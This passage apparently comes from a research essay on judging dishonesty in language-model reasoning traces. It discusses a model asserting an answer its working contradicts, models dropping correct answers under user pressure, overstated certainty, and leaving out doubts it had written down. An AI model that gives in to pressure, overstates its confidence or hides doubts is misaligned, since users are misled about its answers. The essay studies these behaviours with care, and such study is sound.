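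When Opus 4.6 answered 48, its own working still supported 24, so it came closer to asserting something it believed to be false than a model that merely wrote 120 once. But a person who keeps saying the wrong word and complains about it is not lying, and the final response hides little from the reader because it also shows the derivation of 24. Still, the answer was not purely a slip, since at one point in the transcript the model proposes to accept 48 and move on.

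The example also shows how hard it can be to say which answer a model believes. The memorised 48 became active as soon as the model read the problem. If a researcher asked for the area three times in a neutral setting and allowed no working, the model might well say 48 each time. The method of Ren and colleagues would then record 48 as the model's belief and classify its final answer as honest, but someone who read the working would say the model believed 24. The model may have two conflicting tendencies and no single belief that its answer could contradict.

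A search for abandoned correct answers would miss this case. The recorded answer was 48, so the final answer would count as correct, and the correct 24 would look like a mistake the model had fixed.

### The model gives in to pressure

A different charge is that a model gives up a well-supported answer when it has something to gain, and keeps it otherwise. Suppose a model answers 120 in 46 of 50 runs, but in only 15 of 50 when the user insists on 144. The user's insistence clearly affects the answer, but we still need to know whether it changed the model's belief or only its stated answer.

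A user's claim to expertise is weak evidence that the model's answer is wrong, although Li and colleagues, who used challenges such as "As an expert, I am confident you are wrong," regard them as social pressure without new evidence. A model that believes the user and changes its answer is sincere, though it may be gullible. The charge of dishonesty is stronger if the user offers only displeasure or a reward, or if the model returns to 120 as soon as someone else asks.

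The comparison without pressure also has to give the model the same number of chances to switch on each question. Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer on 12% of the general-knowledge questions with its reasoning on, but it had eight chances, and Li and colleagues do not report what happens if a user repeats the question eight times without pressure. If the model gave a wrong answer in 1.5% of neutral repeats, and these were independent, it would switch at least once on 1 − 0.985⁸ = 11% of questions. The 30% switch rate with reasoning off would need a neutral error rate of about 4.4%. Nobody has measured these neutral error rates here, so we can't tell how many of the switches the pressure caused.

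This charge rarely applies to the traces discussed so far. In an ordinary benchmark run, no user objects to 120 or prefers 144, so there is no pressure to remove. If a model abandons 120 anyway, the researcher has to name some other incentive. In answer thrashing, that incentive could be the reward training gave for 48, but the model's complaints about writing 48 do not look like an attempt to earn a reward.

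### The answer is too certain

Even if a model believes its final answer, it can misrepresent how sure it is. Suppose at the end of its trace it gives 144 a 40% chance, 120 a 35% chance and all other answers a combined 25%. It then writes "The answer is 144" and mentions no other possibility. The user would reasonably think the model had solved the problem.

In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili considers a politician who says flatly that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. On Marsili's account, the politician lies if he is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true, even if he isn't certain. If he thinks it is probably true, he overstates his confidence but does not lie.

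Our model favours 144 over every other answer but still gives it a 60% chance of being wrong, so by that standard a flat assertion of 144 would be a lie. That seems too harsh for a test that demands exactly one answer, because everyone understands the answer as a best guess. The charge is fairer when the model answers a user freely and could have written "probably 144, but I also got 120 and couldn't rule it out".

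*Gradual Lies* (2026) proposes to measure the degree of a lie as the strength of the assertion minus the strength of the belief. Suppose we give "It's definitely 144" a strength of 1 and "I think it may be 144" a strength of 0.5. If the speaker's belief has a strength of 0.4, the gaps are 0.6 and 0.1. The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate how the wording of a wrong answer can make it more or less misleading. Marsili disagrees, and argues that only sincerity has degrees, not lying. Marsili also points out that the direction of the gap matters. If someone is 75% sure, "certainly" and "perhaps" may be equally far from their real confidence, but "certainly" seems more insincere because "perhaps" sounds merely cautious.

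Leaving out the 35% chance of 120 is a separate fault. On the traditional definition of lying, an omission is not a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Mary misleads her boyfriend without lying. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude such omissions from their test, so a model could get a perfect honesty score and still leave out every serious doubt.

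The charge of overstated certainty does not depend on 120 being correct. The model would have misled the user just as much if the gold answer were 96 or 200, and would still have misled them if it were 144. So the charge can hold even if the model reached 120 by chance, and a researcher can investigate it without an answer key, in traces that end correctly as well as those that fail.

The researcher does need a good estimate of the model's confidence at the end of the trace, and different measures of confidence can disagree. Sometimes the wording of the trace is enough. If the model ends the trace by writing that it can't decide between 120 and 144, then answers 144 without qualification, the user isn't told about the uncertainty the model had just written down.

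Even a clear omission may not be concealment. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 trying many solutions to a 24 Game problem, then recalling only a few when asked to summarise all its attempts. The paper suggests that this happens because the model was not trained to summarise its whole search and because recent text influences its output too much. A model that leaves out 120 for these reasons is reporting its work poorly. The user is misled either way, but the model is insincere only if it still takes 120 seriously while presenting 144 as settled.

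### The model "knew all along"

When the correct answer, 120, appears in a model's trace but its final answer is 144, the easiest charge to make is that the model knew the answer and hid it. This is also the weakest charge, because it requires several further assumptions that the appearance of 120 doesn't support very well.

The model may not have believed the answer was 120 when it wrote that number, which may have been one guess among several or an intermediate step. If the model did believe it, the belief may have been right only by luck, and so not knowledge. If the model did know, a faulty check may have removed that knowledge before the end. And if the model still had the information at the end, it may not have used it when it chose 144.

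Each of these doubts lowers the chance that the model still knew the answer when it wrote 144. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that the model believed 120 when it wrote it, a 70% chance that such a belief was well founded, and a 50% chance that a well-founded belief lasted to the end. The combined chance is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. A full derivation of 120 at step 40 would justify higher values for the first two numbers, but it would be weak evidence about the third, which depends on what happened afterwards.

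The evidence from repeated continuations has the same gap. In two of the traces from Zhou and colleagues, something seemed to lead the model away from a correct answer it had held firmly. But a model that reliably talks itself out of a correct answer would produce the same result, so these traces don't show that the model still believed the answer when it finished.

To support the charge of dishonesty, a researcher would have to show that the model still favoured 120 when it answered 144. That evidence would be enough even if 120 had never appeared in the trace, because the model would be asserting something it believed to be false.
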